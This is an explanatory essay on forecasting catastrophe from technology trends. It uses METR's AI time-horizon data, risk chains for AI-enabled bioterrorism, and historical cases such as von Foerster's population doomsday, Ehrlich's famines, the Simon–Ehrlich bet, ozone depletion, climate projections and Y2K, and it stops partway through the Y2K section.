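# Forecasting Catastrophe from Technology Trends: The Record of Past Predictions and the Case of AI-Enabled Biological Risk

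## What does it mean to forecast a catastrophe from a trend?

Many forecasts of catastrophe take a quantity that has been changing for years, such as the size of a population or the ability of computers, project the trend forward, and infer that mass deaths or lasting damage to society will follow. The method is old, but artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the dispute over it. Some AI developers infer a risk of mass-casualty attack from the steady growth of their systems' abilities. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, for example, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned of "a serious risk of a major attack" with biological agents. Critics answer that predictors of doom have always been wrong. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes AI as the latest subject in a series of unfounded panics.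 The political scientist John Mueller (2026) makes a similar case from a century of failed predictions about war in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*.

### Four curves through the same points

Trend extrapolation is forecasting by extending a measured past pattern into the future. It can be informal. Mueller quotes the historian Arnold Toynbee, who observed after the Second World War that Western wars had come "in an ascending order of intensity" and concluded that the worst was still ahead. A modern forecaster would measure the intensity of each war and fit a curve to the results, but several different curves usually fit the same data.

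Four shapes of growth are common. Linear growth adds the same amount each year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each year, so the quantity doubles at regular intervals. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve goes to infinity at a definite date. S-shaped growth (also called "logistic" or "sigmoid") speeds up until an inflection point, then slows towards a ceiling. The table shows an invented quantity that starts at 100 and reaches 120 after ten years of observation. Each column uses a simple formula chosen to pass through those two values, where *t* is the year.

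| Year | Linear: 100 + 2*t* | Exponential: 100 × 1.2^(*t*/10) | Hyperbolic: 100 / (1 − *t*/60) | S-shaped: 150 / (1 + 0.5 × 2^(−*t*/10)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 110 | 110 | 109 | 111 |
| 10 (last observation) | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 20 | 140 | 144 | 150 | 133 |
| 30 | 160 | 173 | 200 | 141 |
| 50 | 200 | 249 | 600 | 148 |

During the observed decade the four columns never differ by more than about two points, so ordinary measurement error would hide the difference. Forty years later the hyperbolic value is four times the S-shaped one, and in year 60 the hyperbolic formula has no finite value. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the curve must have stopped describing the world by then, though a forecaster could still announce that year as a prediction.

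More observations help most once the curves have begun to diverge, which may be late for a warning. Before then, forecasters have to choose a curve based on some explanation of why the quantity is growing and what could stop it.

### The same problem in AI data

The best-known trend in the AI dispute comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR times human engineers on software tasks and then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. A system's "50% time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the calculation. For each system, METR fits the probability of success *p* on a task of human length *t*:

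log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

Here α reflects the system's ability, and β reflects how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* = 1/2, so at the horizon log₂(*t*) = α/β.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). On a logarithmic scale, such points lie near a straight line, which means exponential growth. Nguyen and Fithian note that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons, so the method does not build in the exponential pattern.

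The gain in capability from each step along that line is less clear. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The latest points are also very uncertain. Lee reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the system had solved some of the hardest tasks METR had.

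The online statistical analysis *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to METR's data, and all four fitted about equally well. One had the horizon growing exponentially, two had it growing faster than that, and one had a ceiling. Under exponential growth, the average estimate for when AI would reach tasks that take a person one month was September 2028. Under the two faster curves it was November 2027 and January 2028, and the curve with a ceiling almost never reached such tasks. For tasks that take a person 125 years, the exponential curve gave mid-2032 and the fastest curve gave the end of 2029. One commenter objected that the analysis had left out systems from before 2024 or so, and that the alternatives to exponential growth would probably fit the longer record badly. In response, the analysis refitted the curves to all the data, and the differences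 in fit stayed small.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that growth might already be slowing. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons up to November 2025, with an inflection point at 6 June 2025. Its squared error was much smaller than that of METR's exponential (27 against 340), but they conceded that the comparison was unfair because they fitted the horizons directly, while METR fitted their logarithms. They offered the curve as a plausible alternative, not as a refutation of METR.

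Later measurements fit the simple S-curve poorly. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the estimated inflection with a horizon of about 3 hours, so the ceiling should be 6 hours or less. The central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already double that, although the bottom of its interval, 5 hours, was below the ceiling. Ge and colleagues also built a more elaborate model, which multiplies one S-curve for basic language ability by another for trained reasoning. Its projection stays close to the exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR found in November 2026 that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. That is only four months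 after the two projections diverge, so the finding is evidence against an early plateau but says little about 2030.

### From a rising curve to a disaster

Suppose the forecaster has picked the right curve. A curve of capability is still a long way from a count of deaths. To get from growing AI ability to a mass-casualty attack, five things have to happen:

1. **Capability:** the technology becomes able to do something dangerous, or to help a person do it.
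2. **Access:** more people can use that capability.
3. **Intent:** some of those people want to cause mass harm and decide to try.
4. **Success:** at least one attempt works.
5. **Failed defence:** vaccines, policing, quarantine or other protections do not contain the result.

A rough calculation multiplies these factors. As an invented example, suppose 10 million people have access to a sufficiently capable system, one in 10 million of them makes an attempt in a given year, 5% of attempts succeed, and defences fail to contain 20% of the successes. That gives 0.01 catastrophes a year, or about one a century. If only one person in a billion made an attempt, the rate would fall to one in ten thousand years, so a forecaster who knew exactly how capability would grow could still be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

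Simply multiplying the links' probabilities also assumes that the links are independent, and they may not be. Amodei, for example, suspects that the people most able to make a biological weapon are now among the least likely to want to, and that AI could break that connection. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) gives a simple mathematical model of a "risk chain" for biological attack, a series of steps that an actor must get through. The model has many weak actors and a few powerful ones, and an actor's chance of passing a step depends on its power. According to the abstract, the most likely perpetrator is then a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous, because the weak ones fail at some step. With fewer steps, weak actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators. So a technology that removes a step may change who is most likely to attack as well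 as how likely an attack is.

Of the five links, forecasters usually measure only capability, and people dispute even that measurement. METR's original tasks were software tasks with answers that a computer can check. The November 2026 update added work that calls for judgement, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that AI systems manage much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trend implies, and that the gap is widening. He bases this on data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. Even an accurate software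 horizon is at best indirect evidence about help with a biological weapon.

The remaining links are harder still. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the barriers to a biological attack are hard to identify, and that it is even harder to know whether AI is lowering them. Analysts who still want a numerical estimate must fill the gaps with other material. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, for example, combines historical case studies, expert judgement and comparisons with similar past events.

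Most arguments about catastrophe forecasts concern particular links in the chain. Tests of whether AI helps a novice in a laboratory are evidence about access and success, and the history of terrorism is evidence about intent. Proposals to check orders for synthetic DNA or to speed up vaccines concern success and defence. Forecasts of famine or exhausted resources have a shorter chain, since nobody needs to intend the harm. A shortage grows and people fail to adapt to it, and the dispute is nearly all about adaptation.

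### Conditional forecasts and self-defeating ones

A forecast can state what will happen unconditionally, or only what will happen if some condition holds. Mueller quotes an unconditional forecast by the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who declared in 1979 that the world was "moving ineluctably towards a third world war". Amodei's claim that AI will surpass people at nearly everything within a few years is conditional, since it opens with "If the exponential continues". So is his general warning about destructive uses, which applies to a world "without countermeasures".

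A conditional forecast and an unconditional one can give very different probabilities without contradiction. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at 40% if governments do nothing and 2% if they act, and thinks there is a 90% chance they will act. The overall chance is 0.1 × 40% plus 0.9 × 2%, or about 6%. A newspaper that prints "40% chance of disaster" has left out the condition. If governments do act and no disaster comes, the 40% figure remains untested, because it applied only if they did nothing.

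A self-defeating forecast is a warning that fails to come true because people acted on it. Suppose engineers warn that a dam will burst in the spring, the operator lowers the water, and the dam holds. If it would also have held with a full reservoir, the engineers were wrong. The outcome looks the same in both cases, and anyone whose prediction has failed has a motive to claim that the warning prevented the harm. Supporting that claim requires evidence that people acted because of the warning and that their action was large enough to account for the outcome. The best evidence is a comparable place where nobody acted and the harm occurred.

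### Base rates, reference classes and scores

A forecaster without a trustworthy causal model can start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable cases, called the reference class. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, gives a nonzero estimate even for an event that has never happened. It estimates the chance of the event in the next trial as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of times it has occurred in *n* trials. If each year counts as a trial, then after eighty years without a given disaster, the estimated chance of one in the next year is 1/82, or about 1.2%.

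The estimate depends on whether the cases are comparable. Someone who believes that AI changed the situation three years ago might count only those three years, and the same rule then gives 1/5, or 20%. That number mostly reflects the formula, since three years without a catastrophe provide very little information. But the 1.2% is no more reliable if conditions in the earlier decades were too different to compare. Critics of AI warnings also choose which cases to count when they take "predictions of doom" as their reference class. A narrower class, such as forecasts from a measured capability, could have a different record.

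A superforecaster is a person with a top record in scored forecasting tournaments. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, whose tournaments asked mostly about political and economic events a few months to a year or so away. Skill at those questions is some evidence of good judgement about rarer and more distant events, but nobody has been able to test that judgement in the same way.

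Tournaments commonly score forecasts with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores run from 0, which is perfect, to 1, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. (An older version adds the squares for both outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2.) Mueller cites as current the claim that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. If the decade passes without that happening, the forecast scores (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01, while a sceptic's forecast of 1% scores 0.0001.

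Both scores are excellent, and they barely distinguish the two forecasters. The alarmed forecaster gave a safe decade a probability of 90% and the sceptic gave it 99%, so a safe decade favours the sceptic by only 1.1 to 1. Brier scores can distinguish good forecasters from bad ones over hundreds of questions, but a question about extinction has only one result, and nobody would be around to record it if extinction occurred.

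## Why did forecasts of overpopulation and exhausted resources fail?

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. They had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years, and the curve goes to infinity late in 2026. The exact day was a joke. Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Readers could not tell how much of the rest was a joke. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found from von Foerster's papers that von Foerster once wrote a withering rebuttal to a critical letter, then learned at the last minute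 that the letter had also been written as a joke.

### A formula that worked for thirty years

Exponential growth assumes a constant growth rate. Von Foerster and his colleagues let the rate rise with the size of the population, on the theory that people who can communicate also cooperate, so that larger numbers overcome more of the hazards that keep other species in check. In symbols:

d*N*/d*t* = *a*₀*N*^(1 + 1/*k*)

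Here *N* is the population, *t* is the year, and *a*₀ and *k* are constants estimated from the data. The estimate of *k* was 0.99, which makes the growth rate almost exactly proportional to the population. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If one doubling takes a century, the next takes 50 years and the one after that 25, so infinitely many doublings fit into two centuries. With the fitted constants, the solution is:

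*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The table sets the formula's results beside United Nations estimates of the actual population.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% |

The formula's estimates were too low at first, by about half a billion people in 1975. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports that the economist Javier Birchenall, in an October 2026 essay in *Science*, found that the formula still beat demographers' conventional projections, which repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s.

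By then the growth rate of world population had already stopped rising, as the formula needed it to do indefinitely. It peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, then fell to about 1.3% in 2000 and under 1% in 2020. But the actual population had been ahead of the formula's projection, and even with slower growth it did not fall behind until the 1990s. As late as 1987, Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The failure showed in the growth rate well before it showed in the total, which helps explain why people date it so differently. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts the visible divergence in the late 1970s, SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts it around 1993, and Yakovenko's own hyperbola fits until 2000.

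The formula failed because the average number of births per woman fell, from about five in the early 1960s to a little over two today. It had assumed that better technology and greater prosperity would keep making the population grow faster. As more children survived, parents needed fewer births to have the family they wanted. Schooling and city life made each child more expensive, paid work gave women other uses for their time, and modern contraception made small families easier to plan.

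None of this was visible in two thousand years of population totals. Von Foerster and his colleagues pointed out that their formula, applied to the evidence of the day, would have let Charlemagne predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The shrinking error led them to trust their own estimate to within about ten years. But all three rulers lived before births fell worldwide, so these hypothetical predictions couldn't test whether the formula would hold afterwards. According to Nautilus, Birchenall thinks von Foerster and his colleagues mistook the conditions of 1960, when their article appeared, for permanent ones.

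Refitting the curve did not solve the problem. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, moved the critical date to 2052, give or take ten years. Yakovenko moves it to 2030 and predicts a peak of 8.23 billion people instead of an infinite population. The UN count has already reached about 8.3 billion, according to DeGeurin (2026) in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. The UN count is slightly higher than the World Bank series that Yakovenko used, but even in that series the population is close to his peak.

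### The famines of the 1970s

Von Foerster's group expected food to keep up with population and wrote that people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. The older fear was starvation. In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), the English economist Thomas Robert Malthus supposed that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while the food supply grows by only a fixed amount in the same time. Population grows as 1, 2, 4, 8 and food as 1, 2, 3, 4. After two centuries the ratio is 256 to 9, so hunger, disease or fewer births must hold the population down long before then. His conclusion follows from his premises, but he had little evidence for the one about food.

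Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, put a date on the argument. *The Population Bomb* (1968) opens by declaring that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". It adds that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate". (Later printings allowed the famines until the end of the 1980s.)

The death rate fell instead of rising, from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, according to Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*. Daily calories per person have risen by more than a third since the 1960s, while the population has more than doubled. The magazine also reports that the share of people in developing countries who were undernourished fell from 37% around 1970 to 8.2% in 2024.

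Reason is hostile to Ehrlich, and two of its comparisons need adjusting. A young population has a low death rate even if its health is poor, so part of the fall in deaths came from the population boom itself. Life expectancy, which doesn't have that problem, rose from 57 years to 73. The 8.2% hunger rate also appears to be the UN's figure for the whole world, including rich countries, so hunger fell somewhat less than Reason's comparison suggests. Ehrlich's forecast was still wrong after both corrections. Terrible famines occurred after 1968, including in Bangladesh in 1974 and Ethiopia in the mid-1980s, but they killed far fewer people than the hundreds of millions he expected, and war and government policy contributed greatly to them.

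The biggest omission from his forecast was the rise in crop yields now called the Green Revolution. Traditional wheat grows tall, and with a lot of fertiliser its heads become heavy enough to pull the stalks over. Breeders in Mexico developed short, stiff-stemmed varieties that could carry more grain without falling, and other breeders did the same for rice. With fertiliser and irrigation, these varieties multiplied the yield of a field. India's wheat harvest went from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, and the world's average cereal yield has roughly tripled since the early 1960s.

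Ehrlich's forecast failed partly because he misjudged a change already under way. India had imported the new wheat seed in bulk in 1966, two years before his book came out. According to a column in the Los Angeles Times, the writer Ben Wattenberg similarly argued in 1970 that birth rates had been falling even while Ehrlich was writing about their rise.

### A bet on five metals

Food and minerals were both supposed limits. The economist Julian Simon, of the University of Maryland, argued that when a material becomes scarce, its price rises, which rewards people for using less of it, looking for new deposits, recycling, and inventing substitutes. According to HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight*, he also claimed that these responses eventually push the price below where it started.

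Mining companies, for example, learned to dissolve copper out of low-grade ore with acid and recover it with an electric current, so rock that had been waste became a source of the metal. Meanwhile, telephone companies began replacing copper cable with glass fibre.

In 1980 Simon challenged Ehrlich to a bet. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Holdren and John Harte, chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the two sides priced a basket of the five at $1,000. If its price after inflation was higher in 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if it was lower, Ehrlich would. A price cannot fall below zero, so Ehrlich could lose at most $1,000, while there was no limit to what Simon could lose. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. On those terms the payment means that the real price had fallen by about 58%. (HumanProgress gives the fall as 36%, which does not fit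 the terms it describes.)

Simon's victory became a standard story in economics textbooks, but the same bet would often have gone the other way. In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) used US government price data for the five metals to run the bet over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 periods, with an average gain of 12.8%. The decade the two men bet on was among the 15 worst for Ehrlich. Ross Emmett and Jesse Grabowski reached a similar result in *Better lucky than good* (2022). They simulated resource prices many times, and Simon won only 37% of the time, according to the blog post *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022).

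Kiel and colleagues' 99 results come from overlapping periods, so these percentages rest on only about ten separate decades of evidence. The periods 1950–1960 and 1951–1961, for example, share nine of their ten years. In an earlier study that Kiel and colleagues cite, McClintick and Emmett used the ten separate decades of the twentieth century and found that Simon would have won five, as well as a single bet over the whole century. Kiel and colleagues' data end in 2008, after a steep rise in commodity prices.

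HumanProgress, a project that argues resources are becoming more abundant, replaced inflation-adjusted prices with "time prices", the number of hours an American blue-collar worker must work to buy the basket. By this measure, Simon wins 54.2% of 110 ten-year periods. Wages have risen faster than consumer prices over the long run, so the change favors Simon. Time prices measure whether workers can afford metals, which matters for living standards, but the 1980 bet was on inflation-adjusted prices. HumanProgress raises Simon's share to 69.9% by leaving out periods of war, since the original contract had a war clause. But it counts the War on Terror as a war, which excludes years from the price boom of the 2000s.

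Metal prices are also a poor measure of physical scarcity. The price of tin collapsed in 1985 largely because an international cartel ran out of money to prop it up. Lawn (2010) argues in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet* that prices show how scarce resources are relative to one another but cannot show whether all of them are running down together.

Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered a second bet in 1995, on environmental trends such as global temperature. Simon refused, saying that he would bet on measures of human welfare but not on physical conditions. Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist, compared the metals bet with a $100 wager on record temperatures that a climate sceptic had lost in 1990. The sceptic thought that his opponent had "lucked out" and did not change his mind. Ehrlich's defenders likewise say that Simon was lucky. One decade of metal prices could not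 settle much, but the case against Ehrlich's famine forecast is far stronger because it rests on more than fifty years of data on food and deaths.

### What *The Limits to Growth* predicted

Donella Meadows was also the lead author of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which she wrote with Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens for the Club of Rome, a group of businesspeople, officials and scientists. The book's forecasts came from a computer model called World3, which was built far more carefully than a single fitted curve.

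World3 keeps running totals of population, industrial capital, farmland, non-renewable resources and pollution. At each time step, it calculates births, deaths, investment, food production and resource use from the current totals, then updates the totals. Growth leads to more growth because factories produce the machinery for more factories. Other links in the model limit growth. As the richest ores run out, extraction takes a larger share of capital, which leaves less for investment and eventually for farming. Pollution shortens lives and damages land, but only after a delay, so the economy can grow past a sustainable level before anyone feels the consequences.

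In the "standard run", which assumed no major change in how the world worked, industrial output rises into the early twenty-first century and then collapses as resources run short. Population falls some decades later. When the team doubled the assumed resources, pollution causes the collapse instead. Runs with early limits on births and industrial growth reach a stable level. The team presented all of these runs as conditional patterns, not as predictions for particular years.

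Many critics remember the book for predicting that metals and oil would run out before 2000. That reading comes from a table of how long known reserves would last. If reserves would last *s* years at the current rate of use, and use grows at a rate *r* each year, they last:

*T* = ln(1 + *rs*) / *r*

*The Limits to Growth* calculated that known copper reserves would last 36 years at constant consumption (*s*), but only 21 years if consumption grew by 4.6% a year (*r*), which put exhaustion in the early 1990s. The arithmetic is correct, but reserves are only the deposits that companies have found and can mine profitably at current prices. Companies explore when they expect to need more, so reserves grow as they are used. The world's copper reserves are now roughly three times what they were in 1970, despite half a century of mining. The book also calculated that five times the known reserves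 would last 48 years, but its formula does not account for continued exploration.

World3 has a related weakness, since it contains no prices to encourage substitution and discovery. *Models of Doom* (1973), by a University of Sussex group led by Sam Cole, found that modest but continuing improvements in resource supply, recycling and pollution control could postpone the model's predicted collapse indefinitely. The prediction therefore depended heavily on whether technology was assumed to improve once or to keep improving, and historical data on growth could not show which assumption was right.

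Later comparisons found that the model fit the data better than its reputation suggests. Graham Turner, of Australia's national research agency, found in 2008 that thirty years of data had followed the standard run quite closely. Gaya Herrington (2021) compared newer data with four scenarios and found that the closest matches were the run with doubled resources and one with very rapid technological progress. The first ends in collapse and the second in a milder decline. In both, output was still growing in the years she could check, so a good match is little evidence of which future, if either, will follow. Reason describes the book as a projection of "imminent economic collapse", but the standard run put the collapse in this century, so it is too early to judge that forecast.

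### Were the warnings heeded?

Ehrlich and his wife, Anne, defended his book in *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009). They accepted that the famines had been smaller than they expected, and gave most of the credit to the Green Revolution. But they estimated that perhaps 300 million people had died of hunger and related diseases since 1968, and said the book's most serious flaw was that it had been too optimistic about the future. The estimate may be right, but it doesn't support the forecast, which was that death rates would rise. Hunger was already killing people on a large scale before 1968. The Ehrlichs also said that the book offered scenarios, not predictions. That is a fair description of the imagined futures in its later pages, but the forecast in its opening is unconditional.

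Other defenders say the forecast failed because people heard the warning and acted. The Los Angeles Times column replies that Ehrlich had already ruled this out by saying no programme could prevent the famines. That objection holds for the forecast as he worded it, though the warning could still have done some good. Fear of famine did help fund crop research. But the Mexican wheat programme began in the 1940s, so the credit belongs to earlier warnings and the people who acted on them.

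The evidence on births is mixed too. Von Foerster and his colleagues called for cutting the birth rate by about half, and according to SciTechDaily it is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Family planning programmes helped many women have the smaller families they wanted. But in Brazil, where the government never ran a national campaign to limit births, fertility fell from about six births per woman in 1960 to below two. A large decline could evidently happen without a state programme driven by fear of overpopulation.

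That comparison matters because some governments used force. Ehrlich had written that population control should come "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". Demsas (2026) recounts in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* that India sterilised more than 8 million people in 1976 and 1977, and that officials sometimes made ration cards conditional on the operation. She adds that Ehrlich had wanted the United States to send helicopters and surgical instruments to support coercive sterilisation there. According to the journalist Charles Mann, quoted in the Los Angeles Times column, programmes in Egypt, Tunisia, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan paid health workers according to how many contraceptive devices they inserted, and doctors in Mexico, Bolivia, Peru, Indonesia and Bangladesh sterilised people, often under coercion and in unsafe conditions.

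Forecasts of unavoidable mass starvation, such as Ehrlich's, made compulsory population control easier to defend, since almost any policy seems mild compared with hundreds of millions of deaths. But Ehrlich was not the only cause. India had been running a family planning programme since 1952, and its government suspended civil liberties in 1975 for other reasons.

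## Which warnings proved right, and which reassurances proved wrong?

Lists of failed doomsday predictions nearly always include the famines Ehrlich predicted. They rarely include the ozone layer warning, which was correct and which governments acted on, and they leave out cases where experts dismissed a danger that turned out to be real.

### How chemists predicted the loss of ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. A thin layer of it high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy part of this layer. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they eventually drift into the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15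 kilometres up. There, ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, and each one starts a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the cycle unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Molina and Rowland, like von Foerster, worried about a growing quantity, in their case CFC production. But they based their forecast on reactions that other chemists could test in a laboratory, rather than on a curve fitted to past ozone levels, which had shown no clear decline.

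The size of the loss was much harder to predict. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual global loss at about 7%. It raised the estimate to about 16% in 1979 and cut it to 2 to 4% in 1984, as chemists remeasured the reaction rates. Anyone extrapolating from the later revisions would have concluded that the problem was going away. In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", because none included the reactions on icy cloud particles that turn chlorine from a harmless form into a destructive one. In 1987 research flights into the hole found that chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the cycle above, rose steeply where ozone fell.

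By then the United States had banned CFCs from most spray cans. In September 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cut into a nearly complete phase-out. Richard Stolarski, an atmospheric scientist, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work as well as it did.

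Stolarski helped simulate what would have happened without it. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, modelled a world in which nobody regulated these chemicals and production grew by 3% a year. That world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere held steady until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years, as the reactions behind the Antarctic hole began there too. By 2060, skin-burning ultraviolet light had more than doubled in summer at northern middle latitudes. In the real world, ozone outside the polar regions is only 2 or 3% below its level before the damage began.

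The science blog all-geo's *It's official* notes that the simulation left out the effect of the extra CFCs, which are also greenhouse gases, on sea surface temperature. A larger doubt is that the 2065 figure assumes governments and companies would have let production grow by 3% a year, doubling every 23 years, for decades while sunburn and crop damage got worse. Ehrlich's famine forecast failed because of a similar assumption. The 67% is therefore best read as a measure of what CFCs could do. The 17% for 2020 assumes much less inaction, and it is already several times the loss that occurred.

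### Seventeen projections of global temperature

Governments did far less about greenhouse gases than about CFCs, so forecasts of global warming have been tested more directly. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with temperatures recorded after publication, up to 2017. They counted a projection as a match if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between its warming trend and the observed one included zero.

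Ten of the 17 projections matched the observed warming. Of the other seven, four projected too much warming and three too little, so the errors do not suggest a general tendency to overestimate warming.

A projection can miss because its physics is wrong or because it assumed the wrong amount of pollution. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues calculated how much each model warmed for a given "forcing", which is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other pollutants, in watts per square metre. Their measure is:

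warming per doubling of CO₂ = 3.7 × Δ*T* / Δ*F*

Here Δ*T* is the change in temperature, Δ*F* is the change in forcing from human activity, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. For example, suppose a model projected 1.0 °C of warming from a forcing of 2.0, but the forcing rose by only 1.5 and the world warmed by 0.75 °C. The projection was a third too high, but the model got the physics right, because both pairs of numbers give 1.85 °C of warming per doubling.

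On this measure, 14 of the 17 matched. The middle scenario in a 1988 paper by James Hansen's group at NASA matched only after the correction. It had projected too much warming, partly because it assumed higher emissions of methane and CFCs than actually occurred. The Montreal Protocol was one reason for the difference. A 1971 paper by Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider, the climatologist who later joined Ehrlich in offering Simon a second bet, projected too little warming and missed on both measures.

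The score somewhat overstates the models' accuracy. The 17 projections are not independent, since three of them come from Hansen's 1988 paper. Several models from the 1970s also got the temperature right because their errors cancelled out. They ignored the time the ocean takes to warm up, which made them too sensitive, but they left out the warming from greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide. One projection from 1970 matched the observed temperature but failed once Hausfather and colleagues corrected for forcing.

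These are also forecasts of temperature, which physics governs, and not of catastrophe. How many people a hotter climate kills also depends on farming, housing and health care, the kinds of things the famine forecasters misjudged.

### The year 2000 computer fault

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved expensive memory by storing years as two digits. In the year 2000, a program that calculated ages by subtraction would have given the age of a person born in 1960 as 00 − 60, or −60. By the late 1990s, consultants and officials feared that chips in power stations, telephone exchanges and lifts might contain the same fault, and that if they all failed at midnight, each failure could bring down other systems.

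*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, put American spending on Y2K repairs at about $100 billion. The UN-backed International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) estimated that private organisations worldwide had spent $200 billion. *The Y2K scare*, by the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005), cites worldwide estimates of up to $500 billion.

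Midnight passed with only minor faults. The Senate committee's list includes late Medicare payments, double billing by some credit card companies, trouble with emergency telephone lines in several places, and a degraded spy satellite system. The committee concluded that the spending had been necessary.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with what happened in countries that spent little. The International Y2K Cooperation Center's index of spending, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country, ran from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, yet six weeks into 2000 the centre could see no significant differences in outcomes. Italy also had no serious failures, although its official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*, the Senate committee was especially worried about Italy, Russia and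 China that September, and a British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy for five weeks around the new year.

Defenders of the repair programme offer several explanations:

- **Low-spending countries depended less on computers.** Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, made this argument to the New Zealand journalist Chris Barton about Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam. Quiggin accepts it for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He adds that the older machines of less advanced countries should have had more of the fault.
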